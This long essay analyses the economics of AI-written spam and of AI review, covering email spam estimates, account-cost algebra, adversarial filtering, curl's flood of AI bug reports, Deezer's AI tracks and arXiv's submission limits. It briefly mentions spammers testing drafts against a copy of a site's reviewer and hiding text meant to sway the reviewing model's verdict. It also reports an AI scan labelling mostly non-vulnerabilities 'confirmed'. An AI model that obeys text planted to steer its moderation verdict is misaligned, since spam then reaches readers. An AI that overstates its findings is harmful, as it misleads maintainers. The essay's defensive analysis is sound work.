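### How much spam machines already write

The best estimate for email comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), which examined hundreds of thousands of malicious and unsolicited emails that Barracuda, a security company, caught between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can be certain who wrote a given email, but humans must have written almost all of those sent before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The researchers ran three detection programs on these older emails to measure how often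 each mistook human writing for a model's, then ran them on the newer ones. By April 2025, on a cautious estimate, models had written at least 51 per cent of the spam. The share was 14 per cent for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a finance officer for a transfer.

Barracuda took part in the research and sells protection against such emails, so it benefits from alarming figures, although the university researchers' method is reasonable. The sample contains only emails that Barracuda detected, so if language models help spam escape detection, the true share is higher.

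The 51 per cent figure is the share of spam written by AI, so it doesn't show that there is twice as much spam or that spam works better. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the AI-written emails had fewer mistakes and a more formal tone than the others but conveyed no more urgency, and the spammers seemed to be testing different wordings of the same message. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, told Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that this was nothing to worry about as long as the spam remained text.

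The price of generating text helps explain why spammers reword messages instead of writing a new one for each recipient. At OpenAI's July 2024 prices for GPT-4o mini, then a cheap model, a million different emails of about 150 words would cost roughly $150 to generate, while Storm's pharmacy emails earned about $8 per million. Generating one version for every thousand recipients would cut that cost to about 15 cents.

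There is no comparable estimate of the machine-written share of product reviews, but Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, found indirect signs of machine writing. Using 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews, they compared the week before each OpenAI price cut or model release in 2023 and 2024 with the week after. Their comparison group was verified reviews, which are harder to fake because Trustpilot links them to a confirmed purchase or experience. After these events, the share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points. The researchers think some firms use models to write negative reviews of their competitors, although Trustpilot's filters may be better at removing fake praise.

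The change amounts to about one review in 300, and the number of reviews didn't rise significantly. The researchers saw only the reviews Trustpilot left up after removing about 6 per cent as fake. They can't show directly that a model wrote any of the extra complaints, and a week is a short time for a dishonest firm to start using a new model. But the effect came from new model releases, while price cuts made no clear difference, as one would expect if the quality of the text limited fake reviewers more than its price did.

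*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no sign that machine-written comments had increased faster in Reddit communities where people ask for information than in others. They may still have increased at the same rate everywhere. The analysis covered 223,775 comments of all kinds, not just spam, and one of its two detectors could reliably recognise comments from only one model.

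None of these researchers measured what the spam earned. A study like Kanich and colleagues' would need access to the sites where recipients spend money. The closest substitutes for earnings are the clicks at the university and the app installations in the romance experiment, where nobody paid anything.

### Human spam was already cheap

Sceptics reply that spammers never needed machines to write fluent text, because they could hire people for very little. Buytaert's undated post *Manual spam services* mentions a service that sold 40 blog comments for $9.99, or about 25 cents each. At 2024 prices, GPT-4o mini could read a 1,100-word article and write a 75-word comment on it for about 0.03 cents, less than 1/800 of that price. The larger GPT-4o would have cost about half a cent.

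That comparison exaggerates the saving, since the 25 cents also paid for finding blogs, posting the comments and the seller's profit. If a worker earns $1 an hour and needs two minutes per comment, the writing costs about 3 cents, which agrees with Kingsbury's guess. The model saves the spammer those 3 cents, but the spammer still has to pay for the rest unless software does that work too.

The sceptics were right about romance scams at the time of Gressel and colleagues' interviews, when insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than paying for a model through its commercial API. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a few dollars' difference in labour costs hardly matters. Scammers have other reasons to automate, such as reaching victims in more languages and not needing a compound that police could raid.

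The reply is weakest for comments and applications on small sites, where each message earns so little that a few cents of labour could make it unprofitable to send. When a cheap model writes the comment, even a CAPTCHA solution at a tenth to a third of a cent costs the spammer several times as much as the writing.

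## Whether better machines help the reviewer or the spammer more

Language models have made spam cheaper to write, but sites can also use them to read and review it. Which change matters more depends on whether spammers still make a profit after both, and simple algebra shows when they do. The numbers in the calculation are assumptions, chosen to be easy to work with and roughly the right size.

### When spam pays

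Let v be what a spammer earns from one published message. As before, g is the cost per message, q the chance of passing review and A the cost of an account. If accounts are free, the spammer pays g for every message sent and earns v on the share q that readers see. The average profit per message sent is qv − g, so spam pays when

q × v > g.

Now suppose that an account costs A and the site closes it as soon as the reviewer catches one message. An account publishes exactly k messages if k in a row pass and the next one fails, which has probability qᵏ × (1 − q). Averaged over every possible k, that comes to q/(1 − q) published messages per account. The account also sends the message that gets it closed, so it sends 1/(1 − q) in all. Its expected profit is

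v × q/(1 − q) − g/(1 − q) − A.

Multiplying by (1 − q) shows that spam pays when

qv − g > (1 − q) × A.

The right-hand side is the cost of the account spread over the messages it sends.

Suppose a published message earns v = $0.001 and a message costs g = $0.0001 to generate. The value of v is over a hundred times what Storm's pharmacy emails earned per message, because it assumes that many people read each forum post. The value of g is close to the 2024 price of generating a short original email with a cheap model. If half the spam gets through (q = 0.5), each message sent earns $0.0005 on average and costs $0.0001, so spam is profitable. But suppose each account also costs $0.001, the lowest price that hired workers charge for solving a CAPTCHA. The average account sends two messages, which cost $0.0002, and publishes one, which earns $0.001, so the spammer loses an average of $0.0002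 per account.

With a much better reviewer that misses only 5 per cent of spam, the site doesn't need the entry test, because each message earns the spammer an average of $0.00005 and costs $0.0001 to write. But if the cost of writing, g, falls tenfold to $0.00001, spam becomes profitable again unless the reviewer misses less than 1 per cent. Without an entry test, the miss rate must stay below g/v, so it has to fall as fast as g does.

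An entry test removes most of this pressure. Rearranging the second inequality shows that spam pays only if q is above (A + g)/(A + v). With A = $0.001, that threshold is 0.55 at the higher generation cost and 0.505 at the lower one. Even if generating spam were free, a reviewer that caught half of it would be enough to make spamming unprofitable.

### How review and entry tests strengthen each other

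The table shows how much an account would have to cost to make spam unprofitable, using the same v of a tenth of a cent.

| Share of spam that passes (q) | Messages published per account | Account cost needed if g is 0.01 cents | Account cost needed if g is 0.001 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | none | 0.004 cents |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 cents | 0.098 cents |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 cents | 0.89 cents |
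| 0.99 | 99 | 8.9 cents | 9.8 cents |

A CAPTCHA that costs a spammer a tenth of a cent is enough if the reviewer catches half the spam, but far too cheap if the reviewer catches one message in ten. If the reviewer catches nothing, an account lasts for ever and no sign-up test is expensive enough. At a miss rate of 5 per cent and the lower generation cost, a check that cost the spammer a twenty-fourth of the price of the cheapest CAPTCHA solution would be enough. A site with a good reviewer can therefore replace its CAPTCHA with a test that bothers visitors much less, though not necessarily do without a test.

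Email providers learned in the early 2000s that a CAPTCHA at sign-up was not enough on its own to stop spam. Goodman and Rounthwaite (2004), in *Stopping Outgoing Spam*, analysed free services such as Hotmail, which closed an account when recipients complained. If each message has a chance p of drawing a complaint, an account sends 1/p messages on average before it closes, so an account that costs C adds C × p to the cost of each message. They estimated that solving a sign-up CAPTCHA cost no more than 2 cents and that about one message in a thousand drew a complaint, which gives 0.002 cents per message. The cheapest spammers they knew of charged 0.0025 cents per message, and prices of 0.01 cents or more were common, so even the cheapest could make a profit.

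A limit on how many messages an account may send each day hardly changes the spammer's cost per message, because the spammer opens more accounts and each lasts longer. Making it easier to complain does raise the cost, and doubling the complaint rate raises it as much as doubling the price of an account. Goodman and Rounthwaite also suggested giving users a further test every hundred messages, but only for the first thousand. At 2 cents a test, this adds 0.02 cents to the cost of each of those messages, and people who keep their accounts for years barely notice the tests.

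Their calculation assumes that accounts close quickly. If the provider takes L days to act and the spammer sends D messages a day, each account sends about L × D extra messages. The internet provider Earthlink had no daily limit, and one spammer with 343 stolen identities sent almost a billion messages, nearly three million per identity, before the company stopped the spam.

### Running up the reviewer's bill

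The inequalities show when a spammer who wants money should give up, but a vandal, a competitor or a spammer who has misjudged the odds may keep sending anyway. The site pays r to review each message, including those it rejects, while the sender pays only g if there is no entry test. Whenever r is greater than g, each message costs the site more than it costs the sender.

A cheap model can read a short message for less than the assumed 0.01 cents it costs to write one. But a site that escalates 5 per cent of messages to people pays about 0.8 cents per message, or 80 times the cost of writing it. A vandal could therefore spend $100 on a million messages and leave the site with a review bill of about $8,300. If each account cost a tenth of a cent and the site closed it at the first detection, the same million messages would cost the vandal about $1,050 at a miss rate of 5 per cent. The site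 would still spend eight times as much as the vandal, but most vandals don't have $1,050 to spend on this.

The site could stop sending posts to human reviewers once the bill reached a limit, but then genuine members' posts would also go without human review. Borderline posts are the worst case because the model sends them to reviewers more often than ordinary spam, and the site has no grounds for closing the accounts if the posts break no rule.

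Spammers have the biggest advantage where only experts can judge the material. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o completed a research paper for $2.33 in about 19 minutes, and estimates that an agent could submit the paper for less than a dollar. Volunteers then have to review it, and if they reject it, the sender can submit it to another conference for almost nothing.

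Companies that pay outsiders for reports of security flaws have had similar floods of reports. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), the queue at Bugcrowd, a platform that handles such reports, grew by 334 per cent in three weeks. Platforms responded with refundable deposits, limits on newcomers and demands for a working demonstration of each flaw. Oyama and colleagues built a model to find out when such rules help the companies. In the model, the extra effort drives away some honest researchers, so attackers find more flaws first, but the company has fewer reports to read.

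In the model's main example, raising the cost of taking part cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reports cost nothing to process, the company's total cost rose from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units. The loss shrank as processing became more expensive and had almost disappeared at a processing burden of 0.2, beyond which the rules saved money. This is the best formal support for dropping entry tests, because it shows that they can do net harm once review is cheap enough. But the attackers in this model never submit anything, so the rules don't hinder them, whereas a spammer has to pass a site's entry test to post. The model also leaves out the flood of reports that prompted the rules, since it assumes that the number of reports rises with the effort of genuine researchers.

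### What a spammer can't rewrite

So far q has been a fixed number, but spammers change their messages when a filter blocks them. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated this as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. Their filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from individual words. The spammer alters a message only if the value of passing exceeds the total penalty for the alterations. The researchers set the value of passing at 20 and the penalty at 1 for each word added or replaced, so the spammer could change up to 20 words. The test set came from a linguistics mailing list and contained 481 spam messages and 2,412 good ones.

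| Spammer's behaviour | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by a filter that expects the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sends messages unaltered | 94 | not applicable |
| Adds innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding harmless words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The second filter worked out which original messages the spammer might have altered to produce the one it received, which brought misses back to their original level. Synonyms were harder to counter. They raised q from 0.20 to 0.85, and adapting the filter lowered it only to 0.34. At the assumed prices, with g at 0.01 cents, spam would be profitable in all three cases on a site with free accounts. If an account cost a tenth of a cent, spam would be profitable only at 0.85. A modest entry test can therefore make spam unprofitable even when the filter has only partly adapted.

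The filter could recover because it had information about the spammer's methods and costs. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep reacting, the contest never settled. The spammer padded messages with words typical of good mail, so the filter gave those words less weight. The spammer switched to other words, the filter restored the weight of the first set, and the spammer returned to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. In theory, such a contest can have a stable outcome. Dritsoula et al. (2017) studied a game in which the attacker weighs the gain against the cost of getting caught, while the defender weighs catches against false alarms. They found an efficient way to compute all its Nash equilibria, the pairs of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. Real spammers and sites know much less about each other than the players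 in these games.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a game in which the defender moves first. A "Jury" publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant" then alters its input if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of the change. The Jury should therefore choose its rule based on who will pass after altering their inputs, not who passes now. In one example, a school admits children whose parents own many books. Parents can buy books they never read, so the school should either require so many that few parents would bother or use a criterion that is harder to buy.

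The experiment used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places, and half of them were spam. The cost of a change was the income a spammer would lose by making it. Deleting a link or a phone number was expensive because it defeated the purpose of the message. Posting on the page of a less popular place was also expensive, while adding words was nearly free. A filter built around these costs beat a standard one even when spammers altered their messages only slightly, and even when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. The researchers simulated the spammers' reactions and chose the cost figures by rough judgement, so the experiment shows that the approach can work, but not how well it would do against real spammers.

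Its lesson has become more important since language models made rewording almost effortless. A reviewer that relies on style now relies on what a spammer can change most easily. The link, the product and the payment page still take effort to hide, and a spammer who leaves them out earns less. In the model's terms, the spammer can raise q only by lowering v.

However, Hardt and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, finding even an approximately best classifier is computationally intractable for some cost functions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can also be hard to find a classifier that is merely better than similar ones. These are worst-case results, and a site can do well without the best classifier, but they give little reason to expect more computing power to settle the matter permanently.

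### Closing accounts

A spammer sees only the results of its own messages, while a site sees the results of everybody's. Boing Boing's *Fighting spam with captured botnet hosts* (2010) describes researchers who let a botnet infect an isolated computer, worked out the template behind the messages it sent and passed the template to filters. Michael O'Reirdan, who chaired an industry group against email abuse, liked the approach but warned that even a one-minute delay would leave time for a very large campaign.

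A language model can avoid templates, but accounts that push the same product still have something in common. At Earthlink, staff linked the spammer's accounts through similar passwords and, for a while, a shared phone number. The work took 20 to 30 hours a week for that one spammer. A program can now make many such comparisons with little effort, and they make an entry test much more effective. If one detection closes ten linked accounts, the spammer has to replace all ten, so the cost of accounts per message rises tenfold. In the table's third row, where nine messages in ten get through, an account at a site that could do this would need to cost only 0.08 cents instead of 0.8.

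The threat of a penalty also affects behaviour before anyone breaks a rule. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) study an institution that can both score applicants and check their claims. In their example, an applicant can honestly earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or lie about assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught adds a penalty of 2. If the institution catches 5 per cent of lies, lying costs an average of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If it catches 40 per cent, lying costs an average of 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The deterrent depends only on the product of the detection rate and the penalty, so a heavier penalty can make up for less frequent detection.

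Websites usually penalize spammers by closing their accounts. If a spammer can easily open a new account, this is almost no penalty, and the reviewer achieves nothing beyond removing the message. An entry test makes a ban a real penalty because it makes the account harder to replace.

Innocent people get banned too. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks, while somebody who cared about everyone involved would prefer lighter penalties and more checks. Closing an account at the first detection is a severe penalty. Suppose the reviewer wrongly flags 0.6 per cent of good posts, about the rate of the best classifier in Bista and colleagues' test. A member who writes 100 good posts then has a 45 per cent chance of losing the account.

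A site that waited for three detections would reduce this to about 2 per cent. It would also let each spam account send three times as many messages, which would cut the spammer's account cost per message to a third. At q = 0.5 and g = 0.01 cents, spam would be profitable again with accounts at a tenth of a cent, and an account would have to cost 0.24 cents to stop it. A sensible compromise might be to close new accounts at the first detection and give established members more chances, though spammers would then have a reason to buy or steal established accounts.

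### Testing drafts in private

A spammer can tolerate a very high failure rate, as Storm's operators did, and can learn from the failures. Lowd and Meek showed in *Adversarial Learning* that an outsider can send queries to some simple spam filters and learn enough from the answers to evade them. Hardt and colleagues also consider secrecy an unreliable defence, because details leak and outsiders can infer the rule from its decisions. When the spammer loses an account with every rejected message, an entry test makes this research more expensive too.

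But the spammer may not need to experiment on the site, because anyone can run a capable open model at home and ask it to apply the site's published rules. Suppose the site's reviewer passes 5 per cent of drafts, each draft costs $0.00001 to write, and checking it with the spammer's own model costs $0.00003. If that model always agreed with the site's reviewer, the spammer would need an average of 20 drafts to find one that passes, at a total cost of $0.0008. That message would earn $0.001, and the site would never detect any of the spammer's accounts, so the price of an account wouldn't matter.

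The spammer's model is unlikely to agree perfectly with the site's reviewer. Suppose it approves every draft that would pass and a tenth of those that wouldn't. Out of 1,000 drafts it would approve 145, of which 50 would be published. Those 50 would earn 5 cents, while writing and checking all 1,000 drafts would cost 4 cents, so spam would be slightly profitable if accounts were free. If each of the 95 rejected drafts also cost the spammer an account worth a tenth of a cent, the spammer would lose 8.5 cents. A site should therefore avoid using a reviewer that spammers can copy exactly, and it can give its reviewer information they don't have, such as the history of other accounts.

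A spammer may also put text in a post that is meant to influence the reviewing model's verdict and not the readers.

Hiding an account's purpose takes longer but also works, as with accounts that post recipes for months before turning to politics. If an account publishes 50 harmless messages before one advertisement, and each message costs $0.0001, the 51 messages cost about half a cent, five times the tenth of a cent that the advertisement earns. At $0.00001 each, they cost about a twentieth of a cent, and the method is profitable if more than 51 per cent of the advertisements get through. Adding a cost of a tenth of a cent per account would make it unprofitable again. A political campaign values its message far more highly, so these costs would hardly matter to it.

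### More effort on both sides

Spammers and reviewers will both get better tools, which could shift the balance between them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to attack and defence when both sides invest more. In one of their models, equal increases in effort help the attacker at first and the defender later. A program has a fixed number of unknown security flaws, and an attacker can use only those that the defender hasn't found. If there are ten flaws and each side finds x of them at random, the attacker has x × (10 − x)/10 usable flaws on average. This is 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when both find all ten.

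Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern where the defender can eventually cover every point of attack and wins at any point it covers fully. Missile defence probably doesn't fit, because each interceptor may miss, so if both sides fire ten times as many missiles, about ten times as many reach the target.

They leave phishing for later work and don't discuss spam on websites, which has features of both cases. When a botnet used a limited number of templates, learning one was enough to block a whole campaign, much as fixing a flaw blocks every attack that relies on it. A reviewer with a fixed chance of error on each newly written message is more like the missile defender, because ten times as much spam sent means ten times as much on the site. Language models make spam more like the missile case because they can keep producing new wordings. The shops, payment accounts and web addresses behind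 the messages are fewer and slower to replace, so a site has a better chance of blocking them all.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that the defender benefits if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, since the defender can fix them. With spam, similar tools help the attacker instead, because the more a spammer's model resembles the site's reviewer, the better it predicts which drafts will pass.

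### Two predictions from 2010

In December 2010, when machines could barely write a sentence, the science fiction writer Charlie Stross described spammers and filter makers as rivals in an evolutionary arms race. Spammers wrote software to pass for human, filter makers wrote software to detect it, and both had a strong incentive to win. Stross reasoned that if machines could ever master language, this race would lead to a "Spamularity", in which advertisements disguised as people dominated online conversation. The name plays on the singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence.

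The linguist Mark Liberman objected in Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity* that spam wasn't getting any better. Some of it came from badly paid workers and the rest from crude programs, one of which opened a comment with "hi everyone, my kinfolk is frank". He suspected that spammers gained far more from sending more messages than from writing better ones. One reader compared them to fish, which lay huge numbers of eggs so that a few survive.

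Liberman was right about the next decade, when a more convincing message raised g by more than it raised q × v. Stross was wrong about where the technology would come from. AI laboratories built the models that write fluently, and spammers adopted them, as another of Liberman's readers had expected. In Stross's scenario, spammers and filters also compete only on how well they can imitate or detect people, but a spammer can send more messages instead, and a filter can look at the link. Even after models were writing much of the spam email, most spammers seem to have used them to reword one pitch many times. But a tailored message now costs little more than a generic one, unlike in 2010, so Liberman's objection is weaker on small sites than it was then.

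Scott (2010) had made a bleaker forecast that March in *AI spam*. Real artificial intelligence would allow perfect filtering, but spammers would have it too, and their messages would be indistinguishable from human ones. So "the optimal spam filter will be the no-op" (an instruction that does nothing), and whoever could afford the most bandwidth would control information online.

Whether a machine wrote a message is a separate question from whether it is spam. People wrote spam long before machines did it well, and filters caught it because of what it sold and how many copies of it arrived. A filter can still identify a casino advertisement by what it sells, even if a machine wrote it and it sounds perfectly human.

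Even if a reviewer could learn nothing from a post, keeping every post would often be the wrong response. Suppose again that leaving a spam post up costs the site 25 cents and removing a good post costs $1. If the site can't tell spam from good posts, it should keep everything when spam is less than 80 per cent of what arrives, and otherwise remove everything. On the invented forum without its CAPTCHA, about 95 per cent of submissions are spam, so the forum would do best to close the comments.

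Scott was right that if q reaches 1, review adds nothing to the spammer's costs and a one-time sign-up test adds almost nothing. A site would then have to charge for each message or limit how many each person can send. Otherwise, whoever could afford to post the most would dominate it.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation treats v and g as fixed while the site changes q and A, but spammers respond to better defences by changing v and g. Scientific American's *Spam*, an extract from a history of the subject, describes how spammers facing better filters could turn to frauds in which one success brought in many thousands of dollars instead of $5 or $10, and could use botnets to cut the cost of sending. If a published message earns $1 and half of them get through, an account has to cost about $1 to make spam unprofitable, and it has to cost more if each message earns more. Stricter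 review may therefore remove low-earning advertisements from a site but leave the frauds, which harm readers more.

It also gives every spammer the same q, though some may get far more messages past the reviewer than others. Suppose the reviewer passes 5 per cent of the messages from 99 spammers and 95 per cent from the hundredth. The average is about 6 per cent, and at the higher generation cost a spammer with that pass rate would give up even without an entry test. The 99 do give up, but the hundredth publishes 19 messages per account and would keep going unless an account cost about 1.7 cents or more. This spammer could also send far more messages or sell the method to the other 99.

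A defence that makes one forum unprofitable to spam may push spammers to another, so a site's own figures can overstate how much the defence reduces spam across the web.

Finally, the site in this model wants to keep out as much spam as it can, and readers never change how they behave. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, include the choices of a dominant platform, content producers and consumers. They assume that AI can replace labour in making poor content but mostly assists it in making good content, so cheaper AI favours the poor kind. They find a stable but inefficient outcome, which they attribute partly to poor governance by the platform. A site that earns money from activity may tolerate more spam than its readers would like. Readers who lose patience pay less attention to every message, which lowers v for the spammer but also the value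 of everything genuine members write.

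## Machine-written submissions that pass review and still overwhelm people

The calculations so far assume that readers don't want to see spam. In October 2010 the web comic xkcd joked about what happens when that stops being true. In the comic, a designer whose CAPTCHAs no longer keep programs out replaces them with a system that asks each new user to rate other people's comments as constructive or not, then write one for others to rate. When a friend asks what will happen once spammers train their bots to write constructive, helpful comments, the designer answers that the mission will then be accomplished.

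Readers of Language Log's *Just add "intelligent" and "informed" …* (2010) soon objected to the scheme. They pointed out that bots could rate one another's comments as constructive, and that popular comments are often wrong, as one reader had seen on Slashdot. Another replied that an established community would rarely trust a spammer's account enough to count its ratings. A good automated reviewer would remove most of these problems, because the site would no longer depend on users' votes. The designer's main claim, that a helpful comment is welcome whoever or whatever wrote it, would still stand.

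The claim is right when a post's whole value lies in its text. If a comment supplies a spreadsheet formula that works, the reader can try it in seconds and has no reason to care where it came from. But a comment that a hotel was quiet is useful only if the writer slept there, which no reviewer can tell from the text. Helpful comments can also serve a hidden interest. If one seller writes ten good answers about frying pans that all mention the same brand, a reader will take them for ten independent opinions. One reader of Eden's blog, shkspr.mobi, thought the staged conversation about casinos was bringing the strip closer to reality, and another had seen the same format all over YouTube. Finally, some claims take far longer to check than to make.

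Even posts that meet the designer's standard compete for readers' time. Suppose the invented forum has 500 readers who each read 60 posts a day. With 1,000 posts a day, the average post gets 30 readers. If bots add 20,000 equally good posts, the average falls to 1.4. Readers lose nothing, and they gain if the site can rank posts well, because they have more to choose from. But members who write posts lose nearly all their readers, and many would probably stop writing.

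### Accurate bug reports at curl

Reports of security flaws should suit the designer's argument well, since a flaw either exists or doesn't, and the people who receive the report can run the code to find out. The curl project, which makes a free program and code library for transferring data over networks, has received a great many of these reports. Phones, cars and televisions use curl, and Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations.

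Until the end of January 2026, curl paid rewards for such reports. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the project paid over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The money also attracted people who submitted whatever a language model had made up. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg first tried to stop them by asking reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little, but not enough, and the project ended the rewards. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted that fewer reports were arriving, although some invented ones had already reached the new inbox.

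daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) summarises a post in which Stenberg described how the reports then improved. Curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March, the number of reports doubled again, and the share that described a real vulnerability recovered to 15 or 16 per cent. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024, and that the quality was higher than ever.

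At those rates the maintainers have to check six or seven reports to find one vulnerability, and they face more than fifty vulnerabilities a year. For each, somebody must verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out which version introduced the flaw and write a public notice. Stenberg was spending almost every day on this and working longer hours than ever. Demonstrating a flaw used to be a difficult part of reporting it, but a reporter can now produce a working demonstration with a prompt or two.

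AI tools that scan curl's code led to between 200 and 300 fixes in eight to ten months, and others comment on proposed changes alongside human reviewers. The tools are much worse at judging whether a bug is a security risk. In May a scan with Anthropic's Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the curl team accepted one. In November another Anthropic service sent 45 vulnerability reports in a single email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one proposed a change that would have created the flaw it described. The team accepted so few as vulnerabilities partly because the project had recently become stricter about what counts as one.

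Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI-written vulnerability reports, because most are accurate and the flaws expose users no matter who finds them. To limit the flow instead, Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the curl project would accept no vulnerability reports in July.

Such a pause could delay a serious report. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced an early October release that would fix 22 flaws, including one of the worst in years. An Anthropic researcher had found that flaw using the service that later sent the 45 mostly trivial reports. The report arrived on 15 September, six weeks after the pause ended, and the team confirmed it within hours. If it had arrived in early July, it would have waited a month. The pause doesn't seem to have delayed any report that serious, and Stenberg said it was possibly the project's best decision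 in a long while. The maintainers felt relief within days and went back to work they had neglected.

Since 26 October curl has also required reporters to post less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per report and that it gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before a fix is out.

Curl's situation is close to the one in the strip. Invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and each accurate one improves the software for its users. But that benefit is spread across billions of devices, while a handful of maintainers do the checking. More money would help by letting the project pay more developers. Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the pause, which might have led worried companies to sign a contract, but none did.

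### Songs that almost nobody plays

In October 2026, the French music streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. In August 2025 it was receiving nearly 30,000 a day, or about a fifth of new music (Michigan Public, 2025). Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that these tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening, and that up to 85 per cent of that listening was fraudulent in 2025. If both percentages apply to the same period, genuine plays of AI music could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

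In streaming fraud, someone uploads songs and has programs play them to collect royalties. The law firm Venable (2026) describes a North Carolina musician who pleaded guilty to a scheme in which bot accounts played hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times, earning more than $8 million. AI probably helped by supplying enough songs to spread the plays thinly. A billion plays over 200,000 songs is only 5,000 each, which would not look odd for a minor artist. A reviewer who listened to any one song would have found nothing wrong, because the fraud was in the plays.

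Fraudsters use ordinary music too. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts fraud at 8 per cent of all streams in 2025. On the company's figures, AI tracks would account for between a tenth and a third of the fraudulent streams, so removing them all would leave most of the fraud in place.

Deezer does use software to judge music, but only to decide whether AI made a track, not whether the track is any good. The software looks for traces that song generators leave in the sound, usually inaudible to people. Deezer says the detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 made by people. If Deezer receives 90,000 AI tracks a day and as many made by people, that is about 180 misses and fewer than nine false alarms. These are Deezer's own figures, and it sells the detector to others. Michigan Public reports that the company's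 researchers had acknowledged that the detector recognised only certain generators and that uploaders could get round it. Deezer has since claimed progress on generators new to the detector, but a miss rate measured on familiar ones is weak evidence of how well it detects the rest.

Deezer labels the AI tracks it detects rather than removing them all, leaves them out of its recommendations and playlists, and pays nothing for fraudulent plays. In July it said it would also delete AI tracks that had been used for fraud or had not been played for six months. These measures limit what listeners come across and how much Deezer stores, but not how much anyone may upload. Leaving AI tracks out of recommendations also lowers their share of listening, so the 1 to 3 per cent is weak evidence that people dislike them.

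Surveys give more direct evidence that most listeners want to be told when music is AI-generated, even if they can't hear the difference. In a test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97 per cent of people couldn't tell two AI songs from one human song, which by the designer's reasoning leaves them no grounds for complaint. Yet *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of 9,000 people in eight countries wanted labels on AI music, and 72 per cent of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommended a fully AI-generated track. Only 41 per cent of streaming users wanted to filter such music out, so many of those who want a label would still listen.

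Without a label, listeners seem not to know which of their music is AI-generated. In the same survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but nearly 57 per cent of the 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 brought at least one such track with them. These are different groups, and people who switch services may not be typical. Deezer also sells technology for detecting AI music, so it gains from public concern about it.

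### arXiv's limit on papers

Publishers faced this problem early. Willison (2023) noted that in February 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld was treating 38 per cent of that month's submissions as spam and banning the senders. Its editor had heard from colleagues that the problem was worse at well-known magazines that accepted stories all year than at those with lower pay or limited submission periods. Websites that promote writing as a way to make money tended to send people to the well-known magazines.

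arXiv, a free archive where scientists post papers before peer review, has tightened its rules several times since. From October 2025 its computer science section took review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). HKUST Library quotes the archive's explanation that language models had made papers without new research results "fast and easy to write". The rule leaves the checking to other people's reviewers, who are also short of time.

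In July 2026 the archive addressed careless submissions. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. The archive requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. Few innocent people will be suspended under this standard, but it can't catch an author who deletes the note and checks the references, however little the paper contains.

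Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, counted 40,363 submissions to the archive in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. The 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests for staff and volunteer moderators. 闻乐 (2026) reports that submissions to the archive's AI category grew more than sixfold over those two years, while the rest roughly doubled. 闻乐 also reports that the archive complained of thin papers and of "salami papers", in which authors slice one piece of research into several.

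On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators spend time on them too. An older limit of three papers under consideration at once still applies. Boboris calls the new limit a stopgap that will give the archive time to improve its moderation tools and decide what to expect of authors who use AI.

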